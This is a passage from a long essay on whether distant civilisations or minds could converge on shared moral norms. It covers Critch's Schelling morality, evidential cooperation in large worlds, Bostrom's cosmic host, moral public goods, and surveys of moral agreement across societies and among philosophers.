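2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good", as opposed to "stealing is sometimes acceptable". If everyone encouraged theft, every part of a civilisation would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies from every other part. The exceptions are contrived. A commune isn't one of them, because its members still need to know who will have the tractor on Monday.
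3. This difference is itself easy to notice. The argument in step 1 is short and general, while any counterexample needs special assumptions.
4. Respondents who are trying to match will expect each other to notice the difference, which makes "bad" the obvious choice.
5. "Bad" is therefore the answer that most of the population would give.

Step 1 depends on what Critch calls scale invariance. A norm against theft helps people in a village prosper, villages form a country, and countries form something larger. Such a norm should spread as groups grow and combine, and larger civilisations also contribute more respondents. A norm of robbing the next village may help the robbers, but it makes a country of villages harder to hold together. Critch also suggests a version of the norm that extends itself, namely that it is good to have norms against stealing at every scale of organisation.

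Critch accepts that the conclusion is nearly built into the definition, since few people would expect a civilisation to benefit from having its expectations upset. This is partly deliberate, because strangers can count on each other to find an argument only if it is very short. Steps 3 and 4 are more interesting because they turn a near-truism about what helps civilisations into a prediction about what strangers would say. Critch doesn't rule out that a more complex argument could overturn the prediction, and describes a case in which the simple argument is misleading.

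The same pattern supports trade that benefits both sides. A civilisation is made of parts that must survive and grow, and such trade usually helps them do so. Some parts grow at the expense of the whole, as tumours do, but cancer tends to kill its host. Critch also counts honesty and healing as Schelling-good, and lying and killing as Schelling-bad.

Other questions are much harder. Critch speculates that it is Schelling-bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. But an argument for this has to involve love, sex and maleness, which depend on our species' biology and history, whereas almost any intelligent being would understand the difference between dead and alive. Humans have disagreed bitterly about homosexuality but hardly at all about whether theft counts against a plan, so the method seems to work best on questions where humans already agree.

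### Recognising a norm and following it

A band of raiders could work out that strangers would call stealing bad, teach their children that it is bad, and go on raiding. They would recognise and endorse the norm without following it. They might instead recognise it and openly reject it. Critch claims only that respondents would recognise Schelling norms, and gives the example of communities where everyone knew that the matching answer about premarital sex was "bad", although most people were having it.

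A Schelling answer needn't be a common norm. Suppose 1% of civilisations have a norm that X is good and gain slightly from it, 99% have no norm about X, and almost none have a norm that X is bad. If it is easy to see that the first norm is more useful than the second, "good" could still be the answer everyone would converge on.

Economists have used matching games to measure social norms. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) asked people about versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another player who has no say. Participants rated how socially appropriate each choice was, on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They earned money if their rating matched the most common one in their group, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate,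 even if they disagreed.

In one version, the dictator started with $10 and could give any of it away. In another, each player started with $5, and the dictator could either give money or take it. The same final divisions were possible in both, but participants considered it less appropriate to leave the other player with nothing when this meant taking that player's $5. When other people then played the games, dictators were more generous in the version that allowed taking. Krupka and Weber could explain this difference, and differences between several earlier experiments, by assuming that people care both about money and about doing what others consider appropriate.

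Matching games therefore measure something that influences what people do, although many people will still break a norm if it pays well enough. But Krupka and Weber's participants could use their common culture to guess each other's ratings, which members of G could not do. Their ratings also depended on how a division of money came about. A moral function that depends only on how much money each person ends up with would give the same division the same number however it came about.

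Critch doesn't assume moral realism but thinks a limited form of it follows. For a given population, C(Q) has the same correct answer whoever is asking, and no individual can change it by disagreeing. Someone who said that stealing was Schelling-good would be mistaken, as they could be about the result of an election. But unlike the moral facts that realists usually have in mind, Schelling answers depend entirely on what minds would say. Critch compares them to a decision that all the minds in the population make together and that each mind has almost no control over.

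The AI safety researcher known as davidad holds the more ambitious view that a way of being is ethical because it has more "reality-juice", or roughly a larger share of existence. On this view, it has more because minds elsewhere in the multiverse use a kind of Schelling-point policy to choose which worlds to simulate, and so help determine what exists. Critch's argument about stealing doesn't assume that minds have this influence, since it concerns only what they would answer.

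### How to divide the question, and whom to ask

One commenter on Critch's post thinks a civilisation that robs outsiders would find the question about stealing unnatural, because it combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If someone asked about them separately, this civilisation would expect everyone to agree that the first is bad and the second is good.

Critch replies that theft between groups is theft at the next scale, where the groups are members of a larger group that can prosper through trade or collapse through conflict. The robbers have applied the norm only within their own group, and they could see that larger groups would need it too. Critch does suspect that if the question were whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders, the answer might be outsiders, perhaps because groups deal with them less often.

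The reply works as long as there is a larger group for the norm to benefit, as when villages gain from belonging to a peaceful country. But a civilisation that has filled its galaxy might never belong to anything larger, in which case it would gain nothing from extending the norm to strangers. The commenter who raised the objection finds the argument from scale plausible, but points out that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, which makes conflict between nations harder to escape than conflict between neighbours.

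The answer also depends on the population. One commenter, who has lived in Paris for most of their life, first thought of meeting in the square in front of Notre-Dame, from which France measures its road distances. When the commenter asked Google's Gemini where to meet, it suggested the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. In the moral case, robbers might likewise imagine a population of civilisations that are successful in the same way as their own. The commenter who raised the case of outsiders adds that if we weight beings by the resources they command, Critch probably gives too little weight to bacteria and to lone agents that have consumed their home planets.

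Critch suggests a way to make the choice of population less arbitrary. We start with any broad population, ask what population each member would have chosen, and repeat the process with the average of their choices. Suppose there are only traders and raiders. Traders would choose a population of 80% traders, and raiders would choose one of 40% traders. If we start with equal numbers, the average is 60% traders. The next round gives 64%, and further rounds approach two-thirds. In this example, we would reach the same figure from any starting mix.

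A commenter worries that the procedure could let solipsists, agents who believe that only agents like themselves exist, take over. Suppose every other agent gives the solipsists 1% of the weight, while the solipsists give themselves all of it. The others then lose 1% of their share in each round. Even if there were no solipsists at the start, they would make up about 63% of the population after 100 rounds, and eventually nearly all of it. Critch replies that civilisations do better when their members take account of each other, so solipsism isn't the kind of norm that spreads. This is a good reason to expect few solipsists, but the averaging would still favour them, since even a rare type like this takes over if everyone else gives it some weight. Critch could stop after a few rounds, and expects "stealing is bad" to hold at every stage for most people's starting populations. But the number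 of rounds would then be one more arbitrary choice.

### A civilisation with no use for the norm

In another comment on Critch's post, Dai describes working with AI coding agents. When one goes in the wrong direction, Dai shuts it down and reclaims its resources, and the agents do the same to their own sub-agents. Dai then imagines a civilisation like this, with countless agents aligned to one central superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Stealing might be considered good there, because asking for permission wastes resources, or the question might never arise.

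Dai concludes that "stealing is bad" depends on our own situation. Humans can't align their helpers perfectly, so different people's aims conflict, and theft becomes a moral issue. People also gain less from seizing resources than they would if they could create a perfectly loyal agent to use them.

Critch questions whether Dai's agents are separate enough for anyone to steal from them. If Dai overrode more than half of what an agent produced, it would be odd to call it an agent in its own right. Dai answers that this misses the main point, which is that stealing is an obvious moral question for humans but perhaps not for other civilisations. Critch replies that the example came from earlier work on the boundaries between agents and their environment. According to Critch, wherever agents persist, there are norms or tendencies to respect their boundaries, and "stealing" was the closest English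 word for one way of violating them. Critch adds that the respondents consider the same question only as a premise of the thought experiment, and that the argument doesn't assume actual civilisations are trying to agree about stealing.

The reply answers Dai's original objection, because a civilisation without internal theft could still work out what others would say about stealing. But Dai's example also weakens step 1 of the argument, the claim that most civilisations, weighted by population, would develop a norm against stealing. If large civilisations tend to be made of aligned copies, much of the population lives where the norm has no use. Some of those civilisations also grew by force and have seen it work. They might still reach the answer "bad", but not every respondent would think of the argument for it first.

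A similar doubt applies to creatures with no power. One commenter proposes that the cosmic answer is that exploiting powerless sentient beings is good. Critch disagrees, though he is less confident about this than about stealing. He argues that most beings would want protection in case they became powerless, and would expect others to want it too. The commenter points out that no powerful aliens have come to make humans behave better. Critch answers that agents can recognise a norm without enforcing it.

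The appeal to insurance is reasonable for beings who might lose their power, but not for a civilisation that was sure of keeping it. Since Critch's definition of stealing covers only victims capable of mutual coordination, taking a calf's milk might not count as stealing. Another commenter asks why a coalition of advanced civilisations would see creatures like us as agents covered by its norms, when we don't extend such norms to oysters or our own mitochondria.

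### Whether to act on the answer

In the comments on Critch's post, Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, asks why anyone would want to follow cosmic Schelling morality. Habryka suspects that the cosmic Schelling answer to "Should you follow your own moral sense or the cosmic Schelling answer?" would be to follow your own moral sense.

Critch finds this mostly reasonable and asks only that people include Schelling answers among the things they consider, largely for practical reasons. An agent that follows simple, widely recognisable norms will find more partners and make fewer enemies. A civilisation that follows them will look like a promising partner to any others that are watching, and less like a threat to contain. Critch also expects a destructive conflict between humans and AI systems to be less likely if both give these norms some weight.

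These reasons are good for an agent whose behaviour others can observe and respond to, but weaker for one too strong to need partners or too well hidden to attract enemies.

Critch doesn't expect cosmic norms to cover everything. Threatening force to make another civilisation give up its own values is probably Schelling-bad, so the norms themselves leave room for local ideas of the good. One commenter compares the result to Dai's realist and externalist position, on which agents share a moral core and differ in the rest of their values. Critch adds that this mixture is probably Schelling-good. If so, focal points give all agents a few common constraints and leave each civilisation to decide what to do within them.

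Focal answers can also be terrible. Another commenter on the post imagines someone stopping people in the street under a dictatorship and asking what should happen to an opponent of the regime. The safe answer, and the most likely to match other people's, is that the regime should execute the opponent. Every passer-by might privately disagree and still give that answer. Thinking harder in private wouldn't help, because the matching answer depends on what people publicly know about each other. Civilisations light years apart may find it harder to coerce each other, though the commenter thinks they still could.

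### The part that chance plays

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus gave a more favourable account of moralities that rest on mutual expectation. He imagines reasonable people who rank the possible moral rules for some matter, such as property or privacy. They can reject any rule that one of them has reason to think worse than having no rule. Usually several rules survive this test, and people rank the survivors differently, so they can't choose between them by reason alone.

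But people also gain from following the same rule as their neighbours, so a rule becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose two privacy rules have survived, and half of the people in a society prefer each. Each person values their preferred rule at 3 and the other at 2, and the benefit they get from following a rule is that value multiplied by the share of people who follow it. While each rule has half the population, everyone does best by following the rule they prefer. But if more than 60% of people adopt the first rule, even those who prefer the second do better by switching. At 65%, for instance, the first rule is worth 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 to them and the second is worth 3 × 0.35 = 1.05.

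A charismatic preacher, or a few prosperous families whom others imitate, might carry a rule past 60%. Gaus concludes that chance partly determines which morality a society settles on. Its members still have good reason to follow that morality, because it is one of those they can all accept and the one their neighbours follow.

Gaus's test gives each person a veto, which the Schelling version of a question does not. The test would rule out the answer about the regime's opponents, who would presumably prefer no rule to one that condemns them to death. But chance can settle a matter only for people who share a history. Two civilisations that had never met might go through the same process and adopt different privacy rules, each for good reasons, and neither could guess the other's rule by thinking about civilisations in general. Cosmic focal points should therefore be limited to questions on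 which one answer is clearly better for almost any civilisation.

### Signs without sizes

A long list of Schelling answers would not define a moral function, because answers like "stealing is bad" and "healing is good" show only whether each act should raise or lower the total, not by how much. Suppose someone can heal a stranger only by stealing a drug. Stealing it scores 9 under a function that gives −1 to a theft and +10 to a healing, but −9 under a function that gives −10 to a theft and +1 to a healing. Both functions are consistent with every Schelling answer that Critch gives, yet they imply opposite choices. Critch acknowledges that people won't easily agree about when stealing or killing is acceptable, and uses pro tanto verdicts partly to set such disputes aside.

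We might try to find the sizes by asking more questions with only two answers, such as "Is one death worse than 500 thefts?" If ties are as rare as Critch thinks, one of the two answers is the Schelling answer. If each question halved the range, ten would pick out a single exchange rate from 1,024 possibilities.

These questions have no base case. No short argument about the survival of civilisations supports choosing 300 thefts over 400. Humans might settle on 1,000 because it is a round number, but a species with 13 tentacles would presumably not count in tens. A rule for making trade-offs, such as the Nash bargaining solution, might stand out more than any number. The answers might also be inconsistent, in which case no function could represent them all. For example, respondents could agree that a death is worse than a broken treaty, that a broken treaty is worse than 1,000 thefts, and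 that 1,000 thefts are worse than a death, because a different argument came to mind most easily for each comparison.

An exchange about grass in the comments on Critch's post shows how much depends on the size of a thing's moral value. Critch recommends saying that grass has almost no moral value, rather than none, because a value of exactly zero is a very strong claim. Another commenter objects that if grass has any value at all, some amount of it must matter more than a human life. Critch replies that each extra patch of grass might be worth less than the one before. The commenter answers that philosophers have tried this idea in population ethics and that it doesn't work there. Everyone in the exchange could accept that protecting grass is pro tanto good and still disagree about whether a large enough lawn could be worth a person's life.

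## Cooperation without contact and goods that everyone values

Gauthier's argument for keeping a deal doesn't cover agents who never meet. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives them a different reason to cooperate. If two agents reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about what the other will choose. An agent that serves other agents' values can then expect many of them to be serving its own. Later writers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

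### When a choice is evidence

The argument starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think in similar ways each receive a letter and must reply C or D without communicating. Anyone who replies C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while anyone who replies D gets $5. Everyone cares only about their own money. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by replying D. But each person gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

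If the other 19 were exact copies of you in identical rooms, they would reply as you do, so your choice would be between $5 and $38. People who are merely similar to you might reply differently, but your choice is still evidence about theirs. Suppose that replying C raises your probability that each of the others will reply C by p. You then expect 38p dollars more from them and give up $5, so C is better if p is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a million participants, p would only have to be above about 0.00025%.

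Your reply doesn't cause anyone else's. Hofstadter compares the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it, and all get the same one if they reason correctly.

Oesterheld extends the argument to the whole universe.

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of civilisations that will never be able to affect each other.
2. Some of their members reason about such situations much as we do but have different values.
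3. Some of them care about what happens in places they will never visit.
4. They can sometimes do a lot for each other's values at little cost to their own. For example, one agent wants only to reduce suffering, and little suffering remains in its world. It could reduce suffering by one more unit, or create a society of happy artists and scientists worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Another agent wants the world to be interesting, and its own world is already fascinating but full of suffering that it could cheaply prevent.
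5. If the first agent creates the society, that is evidence that agents like the second are preventing the suffering. Both can expect to gain more than they give up.

The second step seems the most doubtful. Agents benefit from cooperating only if they want different things, but they must also reason alike for cooperation to work. If an agent's values shape how it thinks about cooperation, the correlation may be weakest between the agents who could gain the most from cooperating.

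The fifth step depends on one's decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the option it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, so it chooses D in Hofstadter's game unless it also values the other players' money. Oesterheld thinks the argument works under most alternatives to causal decision theory. But in a survey he cites, about 30% of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for this dispute, and only about 20% gave the other answer. If causal decision theory is correct, perfectly rational agents would have no reason to cooperate in this way.

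Too much information can also prevent cooperation. Suppose you are about to post your C when a postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will reply D. You can now learn almost nothing more about their choices from your own, so you may as well reply D. If the postal worker tells everyone, nearly everyone will reply D. Players can avoid this by committing to C before they hear the prediction. Oesterheld applies the argument mainly to distant civilisations for the same reason. We usually have better evidence about our neighbours' behaviour than our own choices give us.

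Because the argument relies on correlation instead of exchange, an agent has reason to help cooperators who could never help it in return. By doing so, it gets evidence that others are helping it on the same terms. Helping beings who don't reason this way, such as chickens, gives it no such evidence, so they would be no better protected than in an ordinary bargain.

### One set of weights

Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a version of this for agents whose utility is a sum of separate contributions from each civilisation. This includes total utilitarians but not average utilitarians, because for them the value of adding a happy person here depends on how happy people are everywhere else.

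Suppose one civilisation loves paperclips and a distant one loves staples. Each can produce p units of value for the paperclip lovers and s units for the staple lovers, as long as p² + s² is no more than 100. If each serves only its own values, each gets 10 units. If each counts the other's values half as much as its own, each gets about 13.4 in total. If both give the two values equal weight, each gets about 14.1. When the two use different weights, each can give up a little of its own value to produce more for the other, and both gain. Treutlein shows that, when trade-offs are smooth as they are here, the outcome is efficient only if everyone uses the same weights.

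The cooperators still have to choose the weights. They could give every utility function the same variance, as MacAskill and colleagues do for moral theories, and Oesterheld considers this a promising approach. Treutlein argues against it because some agents could end up worse off than if they had never cooperated. In Treutlein's example, the first of two players can give up 1 unit of utility to give the second 3. The second can't help the first. It can only serve itself or take an action that lowers the first player's utility by 3 and its own by 1. Both utility functions have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so they get equal weights. Maximizing the sum then requires the first player to give up its unit for nothing in return, so an agent that foresaw this would refuse to take part.

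But what counts as a loss depends on when the agents choose the weights. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control part of a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can take one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes, and they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. Each flavour is equally likely, and a cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to the other. If each takes its own cake, each expects a value of 1.5. If they agree to give all the cake to whoever likes it more, that agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 to it, and the other gets none, so each expects a value of 2.2. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, however, the agent who prefers strawberry would rather not have agreed. Oesterheld thinks agents should commit themselves before they learn such facts. A universal function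 would therefore require them to agree on what information to ignore, as well as on how to weigh each other's values.

### Guessing the same compromise

Since the cooperators can't negotiate, each has to guess which compromise the others will choose. Evidential reasoning doesn't identify a single compromise. Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than acting alone can be stable, meaning that each agent does best by playing its part, given the evidence its choice provides about the others.

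Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be the focal point because it is simple and follows from a few plausible conditions that economists elsewhere might also discover. Treutlein adds that searches for work on Nash's solution return more than ten times as many papers as similar searches for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but admits this may be because Nash published first and was more famous. The conditions are better evidence, since neither of those facts would matter to aliens, though someone who found monotonicity more natural than independence of irrelevant alternatives would choose the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

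As in ordinary bargaining, a subgroup might prefer its own compromise. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of three players gets 3 by acting alone. Two of them could get 5 each by helping each other. They could also help the third player a lot, but the third can do little for them. Nash's solution for all three gives about 4.3 to each of the first two and about 5.7 to the third, so the first two would do better to ignore the third and maximise a function that counts only the two of them. Under Treutlein's assumptions, there is always some outcome that no subgroup could improve on for all its members. In some cases, though, every such outcome leaves someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

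The gains from cooperating also shrink as agents become less confident that those with other values exist. Treutlein considers two types of agent who can spend resources on either type's values. If utility is the square root of the resources spent, and each agent has a 50% credence that any other agent is of the other type, both types expect about 41% more utility from cooperating than from acting alone. The gain falls to about 5% at a credence of 25%, and to about 0.6% at 10%. Cooperation is more robust with logarithmic utility, because the first resources spent on a value add much more utility than later ones. With a billion units of resources, the gains at the same three credences are about 93%, 30% and 9%.

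These are toy models with a finite number of agents, whereas the universe in Oesterheld's argument may well be infinite. Treutlein thinks this difference probably wouldn't change the conclusions, but that a continuous range of values might raise new problems.

### Norms among distant civilisations

Advanced civilisations might coordinate on something looser than a function. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. They might be ancient civilisations, a god, superintelligent machines, or the creators of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists and may support cosmic norms. Its members might have grown alike as they developed, negotiated with each other, or chosen their policies by predicting each other's choices.

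Humans might have a selfish reason to follow such norms if powerful beings respond to what we do. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you have some reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. The norms might also be part of what morality is. Or, if moral realists are right, the host is more likely than we are to know the moral facts. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence humans build should be a good cosmic citizen that respects these norms and contributes to the common good.

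Good citizens wouldn't necessarily all maximise one function. Bostrom suggests that the norms may let each civilisation use some of its resources as it likes, and that a single-minded maximising attitude might violate them. The norms would also determine how much say each civilisation gets, perhaps by giving one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy. Bostrom warns against insisting on whichever rule seems fairest to us. This is appropriately humble, but it gives little guidance to anyone who doesn't know which rule the host uses.

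Critics questioned the proposal's assumptions in 2026. Advanced civilisations would have to be rational in a way that we would recognise, able to coordinate, and concerned about regions they don't control. Their preferences would also have to give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover those preferences. Some civilisations might hide, lose interest in the outside world, or sleep for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. And if one civilisation could impose its rules on the others with almost no effort, it would dominate them, which would give weaker civilisations prudential reasons to comply but not obviously moral ones.

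The same discussion has produced a list of norms that cooperative civilisations might share: keeping beliefs accurate, giving weight to everyone who can be harmed or benefited, preventing extreme suffering, cooperating with similar agents, and avoiding irreversible mistakes. The list is plausible for civilisations that are already reflective and cooperative, but a paperclip maximiser has no obvious reason to give weight to others or prevent extreme suffering. A universe could also satisfy the whole list and still contain hardly any friendship, play or art.

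Critch defends a more modest idea called "acausal normalcy" ("acausal" means without causal contact). Critch thinks that distant civilisations would gain more from working out which norms nearly all of them could accept than from striking deals in pairs. As with Schelling-good behaviour, the best candidates concern boundaries. For example, you should get someone's consent before entering their home, and a civilisation should get ours before visiting Earth. Critch also expects no norm against a species' survival, because most existing species want to survive and would reject such a norm.

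Such reasoning seems circular, since each civilisation's choice depends on the other's. Simulating the other wouldn't obviously help, because the simulation would have to contain a simulation of the first civilisation, and so on. Critch answers that a short proof can replace the simulations. Let F be the statement that two civilisations both follow some norm, and S the statement "if F is provable, then F is true". Suppose both have a policy of following the norm if S is provable.

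1. If F is provable, S is provable too, because S follows trivially from F.
2. If S is provable, both civilisations follow the norm, so F is true.
3. Therefore, if F is provable, F is true. This is S itself, so S is provable and both civilisations follow the norm.

The proof shows that mutual expectations need not lead to an endless regress. But each civilisation must know that the other has adopted the policy, which is hard to establish without contact. The proof would work just as well for a terrible norm, so something else has to determine which norm they choose. Critch doesn't expect these norms to be compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

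### Goods that everyone values a little

Agents can gain from moral trade, in which people with different moral views each do something the other values. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), one person cares only about pleasure, another cares only about freedom, and each owns a galaxy. The first could make their society much freer by giving up a little pleasure, and the second could make theirs much more pleasant by giving up a little freedom. But even if both galaxies achieved 99.999% of what each person wants, neither person would get more than twice what they had alone. To gain a hundredfold in this way, people would need a kind of society that was nearly ideal on a hundred different views at once, and there probably isn't one.

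Agents with different values can gain far more if they all value one thing at least a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at 1. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If everyone chooses happy civilisations, each person gets a million, a thousand times as much. Forethought calls such goods moral public goods, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, because people benefit from their existence whoever provides them.

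Such an agreement avoids the problem of exchange rates. If a million societies were each devoted to a different kind of stationery but also cared slightly about happy animals, each could see, without comparing its utility to anyone else's, that it would gain a thousandfold if all of them looked after animals. A weighted sum of their utility functions would lead to the same choice if the weights were roughly equal. But a sum that gave the paperclip society 1% of the total weight would turn every galaxy into paperclips, since 1,000 × 0.01 is more than 1. The other societies would have no reason to accept that sum, but all of them would gain by agreeing to maximise only what they share. If they shared several goods and ranked them differently, they would have to bargain again.

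Forethought also has a model in which people need ordinary comforts. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what they spend on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on private goods such as simulations of themselves, and g is the total everyone spends on the consensus good. In the model, $100 trillion either belongs to one person or is divided equally among 10 billion people.

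| Who decides | Basics | Private goods | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone spends $400 on basics, at which point another dollar of basics adds 0.025 units of utility, the same as a dollar of private goods. A dollar of the consensus good adds almost nothing. If everyone coordinates, however, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the consensus good, which adds 0.05 units to that person's utility, twice as much as a dollar of private goods. Each person therefore buys no private goods and cuts spending on basics to $100, and their utility rises from 260 to 505. With fewer than 5 billion people, a dollar of private goods would still add more utility than a dollar given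 up for the consensus good.

### Free riders and other obstacles

Everyone in the model would prefer to break the agreement while the others keep it. Someone who switched their $9,900 back to private goods would gain 247.5 units and lose only about 0.00000005 units from the smaller supply of the consensus good.

A contract may not solve this. If people promise to pay only if everyone else does, a single stubborn or confused person can block the deal. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, each person's signature will probably make no difference, so they have little reason to sign. Someone who foresees the contract could also change their values so that they no longer care about the good, and leave the others to pay for it. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary scheme that reliably works and tentatively prefers taxes, which governments already use to pay for public goods.

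Evidential cooperation would remove the temptation to buy private goods, because an agent that bought them would expect similar agents to do the same. It could even lead a dictator to fund the consensus good, because the dictator's choice would be evidence about countless choices elsewhere. The gain depends on how many correlated agents share the dictator's consensus values compared with how many share the dictator's private values. Forethought thinks this ratio could be enormous, though its authors disagree about the size because they disagree about how closely an agent's private values are linked to how it makes decisions.

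The result also depends on people's preferences. Many people seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes and rarely give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. People like this wouldn't buy more of the consensus good just because coordination made it cheaper.

For other preferences, spreading wealth more widely can reduce spending on the consensus good even when people coordinate. Suppose each person values their first unit of private spending at 1 and any more at nothing, and values each unit of the consensus good at 0.005. A dictator with 1,000 units would keep one and spend 999 on the consensus good. If 100 people shared the wealth and each gave up their first unit, they would add 100 units of the consensus good. Each person would gain 0.5 from this and lose 1, so they would all keep their first unit and spend 900 on the consensus good.

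And if people's values had nothing in common, they would have no consensus good to fund.

### Which goods agents would share

People may do better by coordinating with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist cares 100 times as much about their nation's good as about a good that everyone values. If a billion fellow nationals each contribute a dollar to the national good, the nationalist values the result as much as $100 billion spent on the universal good. If 10 billion people worldwide each contribute a dollar to the universal good, that is only $10 billion, so the nationalist should coordinate with the nation. A world of such people would fund many partly shared goods instead of one universal good.

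A good that everyone values might still not be worth having. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be bad, or to keep vast regions of space as nature reserves, which Forethought counts as worthless. Either could be worse than letting everyone spend their wealth on themselves. Forethought thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But if people will put nearly everything into a shared good they care about only slightly, how altruistic they are matters less, and which good they share matters much more.

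Moral realists have some reason to be optimistic, since many people might care at least slightly about whatever is objectively best. But humans might put their resources into societies of happy humans even if other kinds of mind could get more joy or fulfilment from the same resources. Evidential cooperation would include a much wider range of minds, which should make the shared good less centred on humans. However, the civilisations able to take part might agree only in valuing survival, growth and knowledge, which help a civilisation achieve almost any goal but may not be valuable in themselves.

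## How far actual minds agree

Nobody can survey distant civilisations, but researchers have measured how much human societies, philosophers and language models agree. The agreement they have found is mostly about rules and means, such as respecting property, rather than final ends or trade-offs, which a moral function must also specify.

### Sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It uses game theory to identify seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should approve of if the theory is right: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property.

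The researchers looked for evidence in ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of the societies they study. Their sample of 60 societies covered six regions of the world and ranged from small bands of hunter-gatherers to modern states. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

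Of 962 such observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people. According to one paragraph, they admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

No society in the sample clearly condemned any of the seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies and of helping kin in 47, but of dividing disputed resources in only 9. For 156 of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour, they found no evidence either way. They think this is largely because ethnographers hadn't written about the subject, since they found approval of more of the seven behaviours in societies with more written about them.

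The method could detect approval, but not how strong it was or what people did when two values conflicted. The researchers' impression was that societies ranked the values differently and so disagreed about trade-offs, such as whether family came before the group and whether revenge mattered more than keeping the peace.

The categories were also broad enough to hide large differences. The coding rules defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that robbed its neighbours could still count as approving of respect for property. Societies also varied in who could own what, and some allowed slavery. A slaveholder and an abolitionist might both say it is wrong to take someone else's property, while disagreeing about whether a person can be property.

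In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues allow that people may condemn one form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a greater one, as when thieves work loyally together to rob a bank. They explain the Chuuk exception similarly, saying that admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property. Explanations like this could probably accommodate many other exceptions. Bloom adds that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere care about how others treat the dead, for example, and have moral views about sex.

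Some evidence suggests that people in different countries agree on how bad different acts are. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues list a comparison of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that found a general consensus on how to rank various offences and how severely to punish them. This goes beyond agreeing that each offence is bad, but a ranking doesn't establish how much worse one offence is than another.

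Curry and colleagues also cite the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 65 societies about their values, as evidence that people widely approve of helping kin. They point out that such questionnaires usually ask whether someone has a trait or holds a value, not whether it is morally good, so even a very popular answer may not be a moral judgement.

### People who have reflected for years

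If reflection led people to agree, we might expect professional philosophers to agree more than most people do. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the most recent one PhilPapers lists. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The table shows what share of those who answered each question accepted or leaned towards each view.

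| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26%, other 12% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 27%, neither 18%, other 10% |
| Should one divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
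| Should one push a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley? | Yes 22%, no 56%, other 22% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | Yes 13%, no 77%, other 10% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what makes someone a good person. Respondents could accept more than one approach, but 25% chose only virtue ethics, 21% only consequentialism and 20% only deontology. So two respondents picked at random have about a 15% chance of both having chosen the same approach and no other.

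Most of these philosophers think there are moral facts, but no account of what those facts are has majority support. Even consequentialists might disagree about which results are good. Philosophers do agree on some old questions, though. About 80% of respondents accept that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

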